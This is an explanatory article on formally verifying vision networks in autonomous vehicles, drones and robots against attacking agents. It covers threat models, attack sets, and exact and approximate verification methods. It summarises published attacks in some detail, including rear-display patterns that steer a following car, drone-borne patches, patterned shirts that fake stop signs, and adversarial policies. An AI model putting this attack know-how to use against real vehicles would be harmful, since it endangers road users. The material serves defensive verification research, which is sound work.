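# Verifying neural perception against an attacking agent

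## How an opponent can exploit an agent's vision network

Many autonomous machines, such as cars, drones and mobile robots, use a neural network to perceive their surroundings. This perception network turns camera images into the information the machine acts on, including what is ahead, where it is and how far away it is. Its errors usually arise by chance, from causes such as glare, heavy rain or an object that was not in its training data, but an opponent can also cause them. An attacking agent shares a scene with another agent, called the victim, and chooses its actions to make the victim's perception or behaviour fail.

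*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes verification as finding out whether a system meets its requirements. It argues that a machine that makes its own decisions in an open environment faces too many situations to test them all, so engineers turn to mathematical proof, proofs about a simplified model of the machine, or large numbers of simulated tests. An opponent makes verification harder because it can choose the situation the machine faces.

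### A car behind a hostile vehicle

In one example, a car steers by a front camera and follows about 12 metres behind another vehicle. A digital display on the rear of the lead vehicle usually shows an advertisement, but whoever controls that vehicle can display any picture and change it while driving. They can also brake, drift within the lane or let the gap grow. If they are hostile, the lead vehicle is an attacking agent and the following car is its victim.

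Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *Beyond Crash*. They point out that advertisers and vehicle fleets already use rear displays. In a driving simulator, they gave the car behind one route and the attacker another, with one to three junctions on the way. With each of two driving networks, the car behind ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack was less reliable on longer routes, and with either network it succeeded on 10 of the 13 routes with three junctions. In separate weather trials, heavy rain and low sun reflecting off the display weakened the attack.

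Sun and colleagues have more limited evidence from hardware. A small robot car, programmed to drive straight ahead indoors, followed another car carrying a phone screen that displayed the patterns. Its steering averaged 20.5 degrees to the left with one pattern and 13.1 degrees to the right with another, compared with 1.4 degrees with no pattern. The effect therefore persists with a real camera and screen, but a toy car on an indoor track is weak evidence about a production vehicle. The researchers suggest that future defences cross-check vision against maps, satellite positioning and inertial sensors.

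### What the network outputs, and how a chosen picture changes it

A classifier is the simplest kind of perception network. It scores each class on a fixed list and outputs the class with the highest score. A detector also has to locate the objects. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) describes the output of YOLOv2, a widely used detector. YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid, and each cell proposes five boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a set of class scores, and an "objectness" score for how likely it is to contain any object. A later step discards boxes whose objectness falls below a threshold and keeps only the best of those that overlap.

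An attacker can target any of these numbers. If the objectness of the lead vehicle's box drops below the threshold, the car no longer detects the vehicle. If only the class scores change, the box stays in place but the car mistakes the vehicle for something else. The driving networks that Sun and colleagues attacked output waypoints directly, without an intermediate list of objects. Waypoints are points that the car should pass through next, and a conventional controller turns them into steering and acceleration.

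An opponent can exploit a weakness that has been public since 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error. They found changes that a person can hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, which suggests that the weakness is not a random artefact of training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small changes deliberately chosen to be the worst possible. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for the image $x$ if the network classifies $x$ correctly and $x'$ incorrectly, although $|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel value $i$. The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ is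 the most that any pixel value may change.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this weakness to the largely linear way networks respond to their inputs, and a short calculation shows why linearity would help an opponent. Consider a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with positive and negative weights that all have the same size $w$. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about $\varepsilon w \sqrt{n}$. An opponent who knows the weights can give each change the sign of its weight, so that the changes add up and move the score by $\varepsilon w n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as far. A colour frame of 1920 by 960 pixels, the camera resolution in the simulations of Sun and colleagues, holds about 5.5 million values, so the ratio would be roughly 2,350. Real networks are not linear, so the figure only illustrates how the advantage grows with the size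 of the image. Twelve years later, the theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats the weakness as normal for such networks.

The lead vehicle in the example fully controls only one confined region of the victim's camera image, its display. Such a region is called a patch. Patches need not be subtle, since a bright abstract pattern on a screen or a sheet of paper looks harmless to people. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone inside a slowly moving car filmed a pedestrian holding a sheet of paper. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed the person when it carried an optimised pattern. Hoory and colleagues put screens on a parked car and filmed it from four metres away. The detector failed to recognise the car in 90%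 of the video frames filmed along one side, and in 80% of those filmed over a quarter circle.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) used two moving robot cars to compare a sign detector's errors with and without an attack. One car, whose goal was to cross an intersection first, carried a screen. The other used its camera to read the traffic sign. When the screen showed the attack pattern, the second car's detector mistook a harmless sign for a stop sign in 18.0% to 39.9% of frames, depending on the sign. With no pattern on the screen, it never made this mistake in about a thousand frames for each type of sign.

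### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

The following car repeatedly takes an image, interprets it, decides, and steers, which changes what its camera sees next. This cycle is the closed loop, and the driving software in the *Beyond Crash* simulations runs it about 20 times a second. An error in one image may disappear in the next, before the car has moved noticeably, or it may shift the car slightly and make the next image worse.

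Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, showed that a driving system can tolerate frequent detector errors. They reproduced published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. The strongest made its detector, tested on its own, miss the sign 71.2% of the time. They then fed the measured error rates into a complete simulated driving system, with object tracking, planning and control, and ran it ten times at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles per hour. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign.

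The reason is that the attacks worked best at distances where success no longer mattered or where the detector could barely see the sign. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames, and the tracker retains objects it has already picked up. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the vehicle's braking and the rest of the system, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

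Memory seems to protect commercial products in a similar way. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), some attacks from academic papers succeeded every time against particular functions of commercial sign-recognition systems, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than expected. A likely cause is that these systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected.

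The lead vehicle is in a stronger position than a sticker on a stop sign, because it stays in view and can react. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction after only about three in four pattern changes. The attacker still influenced the route reliably, because it watched the victim through a rear camera and corrected the misses. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) considers a narrower attack, in which a pattern on the rear of the lead vehicle corrupts the distance estimate that the following car's cruise control relies on. Only some such patterns both mislead the network and cause unsafe driving. Frequent network errors therefore do not always lead to an accident, and a patient attacker can cause one even when errors are less frequent.

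### Why an opponent is not noise

Suppose a car's perception network fails for 1% of the positions that the vehicle ahead can occupy relative to the car. Ordinary drivers don't know which positions these are. If each encounter puts the vehicle ahead in one position, with all positions equally likely, about 1% of encounters trigger the failure. An attacking agent that knows the failing positions and can reach one of them can trigger the failure in every encounter.

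Now let the engineers improve the network until it fails in only 0.1% of the positions. The risk from ordinary traffic falls to one encounter in a thousand. The risk from the attacker stays where it was, as long as one failing position remains within its reach. Written out, with $p$ for the distribution of ordinary traffic and $R$ for the positions that the attacker can reach:

$$P_{\text{traffic}} = \int_F p(s)\,ds, \qquad P_{\text{attacker}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F \cap R \neq \emptyset,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

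The size of $F$ decides the first number. For the second, all that counts is whether $F$ and $R$ overlap.

In practice, a vehicle sweeps through many positions as it drives past, so ordinary traffic would hit $F$ in more than 1% of encounters. An attacker with a rough map and imperfect control might land in $F$ only 60% of the time. A failure that lasts for one frame may also have no consequence, as the stop-sign experiments showed. Even so, the attacker would cause failures at a higher rate than ordinary traffic. The display widens this gap, because advertisers do not choose pictures by searching for a detector's blind spots.

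### Testing, formal verification and statistical certification

Testing means running the system on some inputs and checking the results. If testers draw positions at random from ordinary traffic and see no failures in 299 tests, they can claim with 95% confidence that the network fails in less than 1% of encounters ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$). This bound is useful for ordinary traffic but nearly worthless against the attacker, which can seek out failing positions and would do as well with 0.5% of positions failing as with 5%. Testers can do better by searching for failures as an attacker would. Any failure they find is real, but if they find none, there may still be one that the search was too weak to find.

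Testing every image is infeasible. Even if each of the 5.5 million values in a frame can only stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has about 2.6 million digits.

Formal verification reasons about all the images in a set at once. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, state the task for a classifier as a search for the smallest margin:

$$M = \min_{x' \in S}\; \big( f_{\text{true}}(x') - f_{\text{other}}(x') \big),$$

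where $S$ is the set of images, $f_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the correct class and $f_{\text{other}}$ that of a competing class. If $M$ is positive for every competitor, no image in $S$ can change the network's answer. A method that establishes this has produced a robustness certificate, and $S$ is its verified set.

Statistical certification reaches a conclusion of this kind with a stated confidence. In the scheme that Li and colleagues describe, the designer sets a small limit beforehand, such as 0.1%, on the probability that the method wrongly certifies a vulnerable input. The randomness comes from the method's own draws and does not depend on the input, so the certificate covers even the worst image in the set. The 299 road tests also end in a confidence level, but it applies to an average over traffic, and an attacker has no reason to choose images typical of that traffic.

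How far a verifier can be trusted depends on whether it is sound and complete. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three possible results of checking a property: the property holds, the network violates it, or the result is unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces a proof or a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also uses this definition of completeness.

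Suppose the true smallest margin for the lead vehicle is 0.05. A complete verifier reports that the property holds. A faster, incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the margin. A bound of 0.02 is enough to prove the property, but if the bound is −0.10, the verifier has to report "unknown" even though the network is robust. Both verifiers are sound. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete and that, in practice, complete methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size.

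Papers define soundness and completeness differently. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) equates soundness with no missed violations and completeness with no false alarms. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) count a method as complete if it confirms every true property. By this definition, an attack search that declares the network robust whenever it finds nothing is complete but unsound. They also warn that a sound proof normally concerns the network as a mathematical function, while the computer in the car rounds numbers and may add them in a different order.

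A sound proof protects the following car only if the verified set contains the attack set, which is all images that the attacker can cause the car to receive in a given situation. A proof for all images in which no pixel value changes by more than ε does not cover a display that can turn a black pixel white. Copying arbitrary pictures into the display region of a recorded frame only approximates the attack set, because the screen and camera alter the colours. When Chahe and colleagues optimised patterns without modelling this alteration, patterns that worked in simulation never succeeded on the real screen.

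### How three lines of research met

One line of research, which began with adversarial examples, checked whether a single network gives the same answer across a set of slightly altered images. Control engineers wanted guarantees about the whole control loop because, as Wang and colleagues note, they had long recognised that an error in one component need not make the whole vehicle fail. A third community studied several interacting agents through model checking, which automatically checks whether a model of a system satisfies a logical formula, including formulas about what agents know and can bring about. Kouvaros (2023), in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, explains that these model-checking tools were built for agents written in conventional agent-programming languages, whereas autonomous vehicles perceive through neural networks. His group at Imperial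 College London therefore defined neural interpreted systems, a formal model in which each agent combines a perception network with symbolic rules for action, and adapted single-network verifiers to check it. Even the basic question of whether such a system can ever reach a given state is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case, so the group's methods check only what can happen within a limited number of steps.

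## What the attacking agent can change, know and see

A threat model is a written set of assumptions about what the attacker can change, what it knows and observes, and what it wants. Engineers use these assumptions to decide which images to verify and which attacks to test.

### The parts of a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which the attacker acts, its goal, its capabilities and its knowledge. An attacker who acts during training can corrupt the data or the network itself. At deployment the network is finished, and the attacker usually works through the inputs. The hostile lead vehicle belongs to deployment. Because it shares a road with its victim, its threat model also needs the physical limits on each change and a list of what it can observe while the attack is running. For the vehicle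 that Sun and colleagues modelled, the parts look like this:

| Part | Lead vehicle with a rear display |
|---|---|
| Can change | The picture on the display, its own speed and its place in the lane |
| Limits | No control over the rest of the scene; obeys traffic rules to avoid notice |
| Knows | The victim's network weights in one version of the attack, nothing about them in another |
| Observes | The victim's position and heading, through a rear camera; never its network outputs or planned route |
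| Acts | Computes pictures beforehand, chooses among them while driving |
| Wants | The victim to arrive at a different destination |

*DRIFT* (2026) describes a much more limited attacker. Its targets are robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker has the network's weights and can compute a pattern in advance. It can then place one sticker, two to three centimetres wide, that covers about 2% of the image from the robot's wrist camera. It cannot change the rest of the image, the instruction or the robot's readings of its own joints. It succeeds if the robot fails its task in any way. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also allows one confined patch, but its attacker wants the robot to carry out a specific action that the attacker has chosen. A proof that the robot's output stays correct rules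 out both attacks, but after a proof that rules out only one chosen action, the *DRIFT* attacker could still make the task fail in any other way.

### The attack set and the inclusion condition

The image that reaches the victim depends on three things, so it can be written as a function:

$$x = R(s, a, e).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, including the road, the traffic and the positions of both vehicles. The attacker's action $a$ includes the picture on its display. The last term, $e$, stands for conditions that nobody controls, such as the angle of the sun, rain and noise in the camera. In this notation, the attack set in state $s$ is

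$$A(s) = \{\, R(s,a,e) \;:\; a \in \mathcal{A}(s),\; e \in \mathcal{E} \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s)$ holds the actions open to the attacker and $\mathcal{E}$ the conditions under which the car may drive. With $V(s)$ for the verified set in that state, the inclusion condition, that the verified set must contain the attack set, reads

$$A(s) \subseteq V(s).$$

If the attacker can cause an image outside $V(s)$, the certificate doesn't cover that image, though the network may still classify it correctly. A verified set that contains the attack set and more is safe to rely on, but it makes the proof harder. The verifier may also find a failure among the extra images, and the engineers then have to work out whether any attacker could cause it.

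The definition includes the conditions $e$ because the attacker can wait for favorable ones. In Sun and colleagues' weather trials, which used a single route, the victim followed the whole route in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. An engineer can't count on the attack happening in one of the other three. The attacker can also move. It can change the displayed picture within a frame or two, whereas closing a gap takes seconds, so it uses movement to choose which states the two vehicles get into. The inclusion condition therefore has to hold in every state the attacker can reach.

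The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with the network's weights finds a harmful image in $A(s)$ sooner than one without them, but both choose from the same images. A certificate for the whole attack set therefore holds however much the attacker knows. A failed attack in a test does not give the same guarantee, because an attacker who knew more might have succeeded.

### Small changes to every pixel

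Most early work used the perturbation bound ε as its threat model. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) applied it to agents that play Atari games from the screen. The attacker copies the agent's network, computes a single pattern in advance and adds it to every frame. With ε as small as 0.01, the pattern cut agents' scores by up to 100%. Adding it took about 0.027 milliseconds, well within the roughly 17 milliseconds between frames. The attacker may not restart the game or rewrite the agent's memory. The paper also excludes swapping one frame for another, because a defender would easily notice.

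An attacker has to get between the camera and the network to add a pattern to every frame, for example by compromising the camera's software. Other road users don't have this access. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that pedestrians and other drivers can affect a car's camera image only in physically realistic ways, and cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. A small ε therefore allows changes to the sky that the lead vehicle cannot make, and it also excludes most of what the display can show.

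According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), much of the work on defences assumes that the attacker's changes must be imperceptible. The lead vehicle does not need to keep its changes imperceptible. A pixel bound is still a reasonable description of sensor noise or a slight change in brightness, which are both part of $e$.

### A patch

Suppose the victim's camera produces images of 640 by 480 pixels, and the display fills a 60 by 60 square. The display then covers 3,600 of the 307,200 pixels, or 1.2%, and each pixel it covers can take any value.

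The display has three colour values per pixel, each with 256 levels, so the number of pictures it can show has about 26,000 digits. A perturbation bound of one level, applied to the whole frame, permits far more images, a number with about 440,000 digits. Verifying the network on all of them would still leave out almost all of the display's pictures, because a display value can change by up to 255 levels and the bound allows only one.

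The natural verified set for a patch keeps every pixel outside the display at its recorded value and lets every pixel inside it take any value. This set includes images the attacker can't produce, since no real screen filmed through a real lens can show every combination of pixel values. It also leaves out some real attacks, because a bright screen lights up a wet road and the bumper below it, which changes pixels outside the display. The display can also move within the frame, where a patch of 60 by 60 pixels fits in 244,601 positions. When the vehicle drifts sideways, its bodywork and shadow move with the display, so shifting the patch across an unchanged background still doesn't reproduce the true attack set.

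### Position and motion

The patch takes up more of the image as the camera gets closer to it. In a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels across, a display 1.3 metres wide appears 60 pixels wide from 12 metres away. If the lead vehicle brakes until the gap is six metres, the same display appears 120 pixels wide and fills 4.7% of the image. A certificate for the 60-pixel square then no longer applies, even though the attacker has not changed the picture on the display.

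Where a patch is placed can matter as much as its pattern. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes an attack on robot arms in which the attacker switches targets by moving the same patch, without computing a new pattern, and tests it in the closed loop against five control networks. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) notes that flat patterns lose much of their effect when the camera is on the robot's wrist, because the arm's movement keeps changing the viewing angle, so it uses patterned three-dimensional objects instead. It also cites earlier attacks that use no pattern and only rearrange the objects in the robot's workspace until the robot plans a bad path or loses its view.

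A drone can carry a patch almost anywhere in the victim's view. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed this attack and tested it on a public network and a public image set. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) then tested it in flight with two real drones. The victim's network estimated a person's position from each camera image, and its controller steered to follow the person and keep them in the centre of the view.

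The attackers had the network's weights. For each of five false positions they might want the network to report, they worked out beforehand which of two printed patterns to show and where it should appear in the victim's image. In flight, the attacking drone compared the victim's position with the attackers' target position, chose the false report that would move the victim closest to the target, and flew to the matching spot. The researchers never rotated the patterns, because a standard multirotor cannot hold an arbitrary tilt. The drone could carry at most four patterns, with one visible at a time.

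Hanfeld and colleagues measured the victim's average distance from the path the attacker had chosen for it. The distance was 0.57 metres with a person and no attacker, 0.47 metres with the attacker alone, and 0.34 metres with both. The drop to 0.47 metres is small compared with the measurements' standard deviation of about 0.24 metres. The 0.34-metre result makes the attack look more effective than it was, because the person drew the victim away from the attacker during the second half of the flight and happened to bring it closer to the chosen path. Drag from the printed sheets also kept the attacker slow. The flights show that a patch can distract a drone from the person it should follow, but they are weak evidence for the "full control" predicted in the earlier paper.

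### Two pedestrians who walk with the car

Attackers can also divide a patch between them. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (*Dynamic Deception*, 2026) put patterned shirts on simulated pedestrians to make a self-driving car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. The pattern was a red camellia, altered so that a detector would classify it as a stop sign. On one shirt the pattern was too small, and the car never stopped in ten runs. Two pedestrians then each wore half of the pattern, positioned so that the halves lined up from the car's camera. The car never stopped when they stood still, but it stopped in five runs out of ten when they walked along the pavement at the car's speed, which kept the shirts in view.

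The paper's control runs show that the claim in its abstract, that failures of the whole system arise "only when adversarial signals persist over time and are amplified through coordinated actors", is too strong. In the runs with two walking pedestrians, the left half of the pattern alone stopped the car three times in ten and the right half twice. The ordinary camellia, with no adversarial change, stopped it three times, and plain shirts once.

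Ten runs per setting are too few to distinguish most of these figures. Fisher's exact test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The result is about 3% for five stops against none, about 14% for five against one, and about 65% for five against three. The experiment therefore supports the claim that two moving pedestrians do more than two standing ones, but gives little reason to think that the computed pattern did more than the flower.

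The pattern had succeeded in 32.6% of trials against the detector on which the researchers developed it, compared with 0.7% for the plain flower, but this advantage did not clearly carry over to the driving agent. The simulated pedestrians also read the car's speed directly from the simulator, while real ones would have to judge it by eye. All the runs used one junction and one driving agent, the only one the researchers tried that obeyed stop signs properly.

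### Behaviour alone

An attacker with no display or printed pattern can still attack using only its own body, as Gleave and colleagues showed in 2019. In one of their games between simulated humanoid robots, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it, each controlled by a trained network. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. The researchers then trained an attacking blocker against that particular runner, with unlimited access to the runner's actions but none to its network weights. This blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It fell and lay in contorted positions while the runner stumbled.

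To find out why, they replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant value. As expected, this "masked" runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but it won 99% against the attacker. The attacker had been winning almost entirely by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the result, since opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time in this game.

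Training the attacker took under 3% of the steps used to train the victim. The method was less effective in a sumo game, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The attacker did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims in that game.

The robots in these games received joint positions as numbers, not camera images, so the experiment does not show that a car's perception network has the same weakness. It does show that, if the network had it, the attack set would consist of natural images of an ordinary vehicle in an unusual place or at an unusual angle. Neither a small pixel bound around recorded frames nor a patch would cover these images, so the verified set would have to range over the vehicle's positions and orientations.

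Some harmful behaviour involves no error of perception. For example, a car can correctly recognise the vehicle in front and still be stuck behind it. Gleave and colleagues chose games with a winner and a loser because, in a cooperative task such as driving, even the best possible driver may be open to exploitation. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained bystanders that take no part in the victim's task and see only part of the scene. The bystanders cut the victims' success rate by 80% in a simulated motorway scenario and by 40% at a simulated junction. Since they earned rewards for damaging or delaying the victims, some of the failures may have been plain obstruction, which no certificate for a perception network would prevent.

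### White-box and black-box knowledge

A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, and its other access varies between papers. In *Adversarial Policies*, the attackers could watch as many of the victim's actions as they liked. In the black-box version of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the attacker submits images and instructions and receives the robot's planned actions. The black-box attacker of Sun and colleagues gets nothing from the victim's network, so it prepares its pictures on another network and hopes they also work on the victim's. The same paper uses "graybox" for an attacker that has the weights but no live outputs. Hanfeld and colleagues would call that attacker white-box.

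Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reduce the confusion by applying the terms separately to the network and to the whole vehicle. Their attack was black-box for the network, whose internals they never examined, and gray-box for the vehicle, because they knew its camera's specifications.

Small gaps in the attacker's knowledge can weaken an attack. The drone in the *Kidnapping* paper runs a version of its network with weights rounded to whole numbers. When the researchers kept the placement of the pattern fixed and computed the pattern from the original weights, the rounded network's answers missed the attacker's target by 0.401 on average, compared with 0.162 when they used the rounded weights. When they optimised the placement together with the pattern, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.052 and 0.046 respectively. How much a defender gains from the attacker having slightly wrong weights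 therefore depends on the attacker's method.

The strength of evidence from a black-box test depends on how much the attacked network differs from the one used to prepare the attack. Sun and colleagues prepared pictures on one version of a driving network and used them against two others, on four routes each. With one, the victim followed the attacker's entire route every time, and with the other it followed between 79% and 100% of the route. All three networks were variants of the same published design, so the result is weak evidence about a manufacturer's own system.

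### What an adaptive attacker adds

A fixed attacker settles its whole sequence of actions in advance. An adaptive attacker chooses each action in the light of what it has seen so far:

$$a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is its observation at time $t$ and $\pi$ is its strategy. JackZebra, the system with which Sun and colleagues redirected a car on 34 of 39 simulated route pairs, works in this way. It stores pictures for five steering directions, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. During the drive it uses the rear camera to estimate how far the victim has strayed from the attacker's route, and shows the stored picture that should bring it back. At one junction the victim's own route went left and the attacker wanted it to go straight on. When the victim began to drift left, JackZebra switched to a picture for about six degrees right, and the car drove straight across.

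By a rough calculation, the feedback could nearly double the attacker's chance of success. Suppose each picture turns the victim as intended three times in four, independently of the others, and the attacker needs one success at each of three junctions. A fixed plan with one picture per junction works with probability $0.75^3$, or 42%. If the attacker can see that a picture has failed and has time for one more try, its chance of success is $1 - 0.25^2$ at each junction, or 82% across all three. Real attempts would not be independent, because glare that spoils the first may well spoil the second.

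The evidence for the feedback comes from simulation. In the test with small robot cars, the attacker showed a predefined sequence of pictures and did not react to the victim. None of the paper's six research questions compares JackZebra with a version that cannot watch its victim, so it is unknown how many of the 34 successes depended on feedback. The researchers attribute some of the ten failures across the two driving networks to crashes of the simulation software, and others to traffic lights that separated the vehicles or roads too narrow for the formation. A more reliable simulator might have produced a higher success rate, but real traffic could hinder the attacker more often.

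Attackers can adapt to a defence as well as to a victim's movements. Gleave and colleagues protected their runner from the attacking blocker by retraining the runner against it. When they ran the same attack method again, it produced a new blocker that beat the retrained runner, this time by getting physically in the way. A defence that stops a known attack may therefore still fail against an attacker that adapts to it.

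Sun and colleagues ran such a test when they gave the victim a filter that smooths image regions with unusually sharp contrasts. With the attack's configuration unchanged, JackZebra's successes on routes with one junction fell from 13 out of 14 to 9 out of 14. An attacker who knew about the filter could prepare pictures with it in place, and might recover some of the lost successes. Even without this adaptation, the victim completed at least 98% of the attacker's route in four of the five failures before it drifted off.

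If the inclusion condition holds in every state the attacker can reach, and the network's answer is correct throughout each verified set, the attacker cannot cause a perception error by adapting to what it observes. Any action it takes will produce an image on which the network is correct. The attacker can still interfere in ways that don't depend on perception errors, such as braking or blocking the road.

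### Threat models that are too strong or too weak

*Motivating the Rules of the Game* proposes that under a useful threat model, no practical attack or defence should always succeed. At one extreme, it describes an attacker with unconstrained input, who can produce any input.

No perception network can be right every time against such an attacker. For example, a vehicle blocking the road could carry a screen that fills the camera's view with a perfect picture of the same road empty. The camera would then record the same image as it would on the empty road, but the correct answer would be different. More training would not help, because a network gives only one answer for each image. The car would need another source of information, such as radar, a map or its memory of what was there a moment ago.

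Pixel bounds have the same problem when they are large enough to include every picture the display could show. Suppose pixel values range from 0 for black to 1 for white. Whatever a pixel's usual value, one of these extremes is at least 0.5 away, so the bound needs an ε of at least 0.5. Every possible image is within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey one. At this bound, certificates for a photograph of a stop sign and one of a speed limit sign would both cover the grey image, and the network would have to classify it as both signs. The two certificates therefore cannot both be true. The patch model avoids this contradiction because it leaves 98.8% of the pixels unchanged, and the rest of the vehicle remains in view.

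If the threat model is too weak, a proof based on it can be correct but is irrelevant. For example, a certificate that covers changes of one level per pixel does not help when the vehicle ahead carries a display, which can change pixels by much more.

For the following car, a defensible threat model would lie between these extremes. It could let the display show anything, appear anywhere the lane permits, and be between 50 and 70 pixels wide, while letting every other pixel change by a small, bounded amount to account for sensor noise and the screen's glow. Engineers could check each limit by measurement, for instance by filming the display while it shows its brightest and darkest pictures and recording how much the rest of the frame changes. They would also have to ensure that the following car stays far enough back to keep the display below 70 pixels wide, because a hostile driver could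 brake to make it appear larger.

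## Proving that a network's answer cannot change within a set of images

Engineers who want a certificate for the following car can start with one recorded camera frame in which its perception network correctly identifies the lead vehicle. They choose a set of altered versions of that frame and use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives the same answer on all of them. Kouvaros calls this the local adversarial robustness problem. The proof is local because it covers only variations of one frame, so a frame taken a metre further back needs its own proof.

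### The query

Verification requires proving that the margin between the correct class and each other class stays positive for every image in the verified set. A network that distinguishes 43 kinds of traffic sign has 42 such margins.

A verifier searches the set for a violation, which is an image on which an incorrect class scores at least as high as the correct one. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on that image. The verifier proves the property by showing that the set contains no violations.

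An example with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the changes to the two pixel values, scaled so that the perturbation bound is 1, and suppose the margin over the only rival class is

$$m = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1.$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the most common building block of vision networks. It outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. In this example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ is the sum unit and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is the difference unit. On the unaltered image, both changes are 0 and the margin is 2.5. At the four corners of the square of allowed changes, the margin is 0.5 at two and 2.5 at the other two. The margin is positive at all five of these points, but infinitely many other points in the square remain unchecked.

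### An exact encoding with binary variables

Many layers of a network only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add them up, so linear equations describe them exactly. A ReLU is harder to describe because its graph has a kink at 0, but a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can represent the kink. A MILP is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

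Suppose the input $z$ of a unit always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Let $y$ be the unit's output, and let the binary variable $\delta$ record whether the unit is on. Four constraints then describe the unit:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, the last constraint becomes $y \le z$. Together with $y \ge z$, it forces $y = z$, and since $y \ge 0$, $z cannot be negative. With $\delta = 0$, the third constraint becomes $y \le 0$, so $y = 0$, and since $y \ge z$, $z$ cannot be positive. The constraints therefore allow exactly the values that a ReLU can produce. This is a big-M encoding, named after the large constant $M$ that switches off whichever constraint does not apply. Here, $u$ and $-l$ serve as that constant. A unit whose input can never change sign is stable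 and needs no binary variable.

In the example, both inputs range from −2 to 2, and each unit can be on or off. The MILP solver minimises the margin over four cases:

- With both units off, the margin is 2.5.
- With only the sum unit on, it is $2.5 - (x_1 + x_2)$, which is at least 0.5.
- With only the difference unit on, it is $2.5 - (x_1 - x_2)$, which is also at least 0.5.
- With both units on, it is $2.5 - 2x_1$, which is again at least 0.5.

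The smallest margin is 0.5, so no allowed change to the two pixels can alter the network's answer.

The number of cases can double with every unstable unit, so 300 of them can produce about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. Solvers can usually rule out most of these without examining them, but when they can't, exact verification can take a long time. Kouvaros and his group cut the number further by looking for dependencies between units. For instance, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ can be on only if the sum unit is on, so the solver can skip every case in which the first is on and the second is off. According to Kouvaros, the group's verifier, VENUS, went in four years from handling networks with a few thousand nodes to handling networks with millions. The larger ones include object detection and landing assistance systems developed by Boeing.

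### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Faster methods settle for a lower bound on the margin. The simplest tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity in the network can take. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 2, and

$$m \ge 2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5.$$

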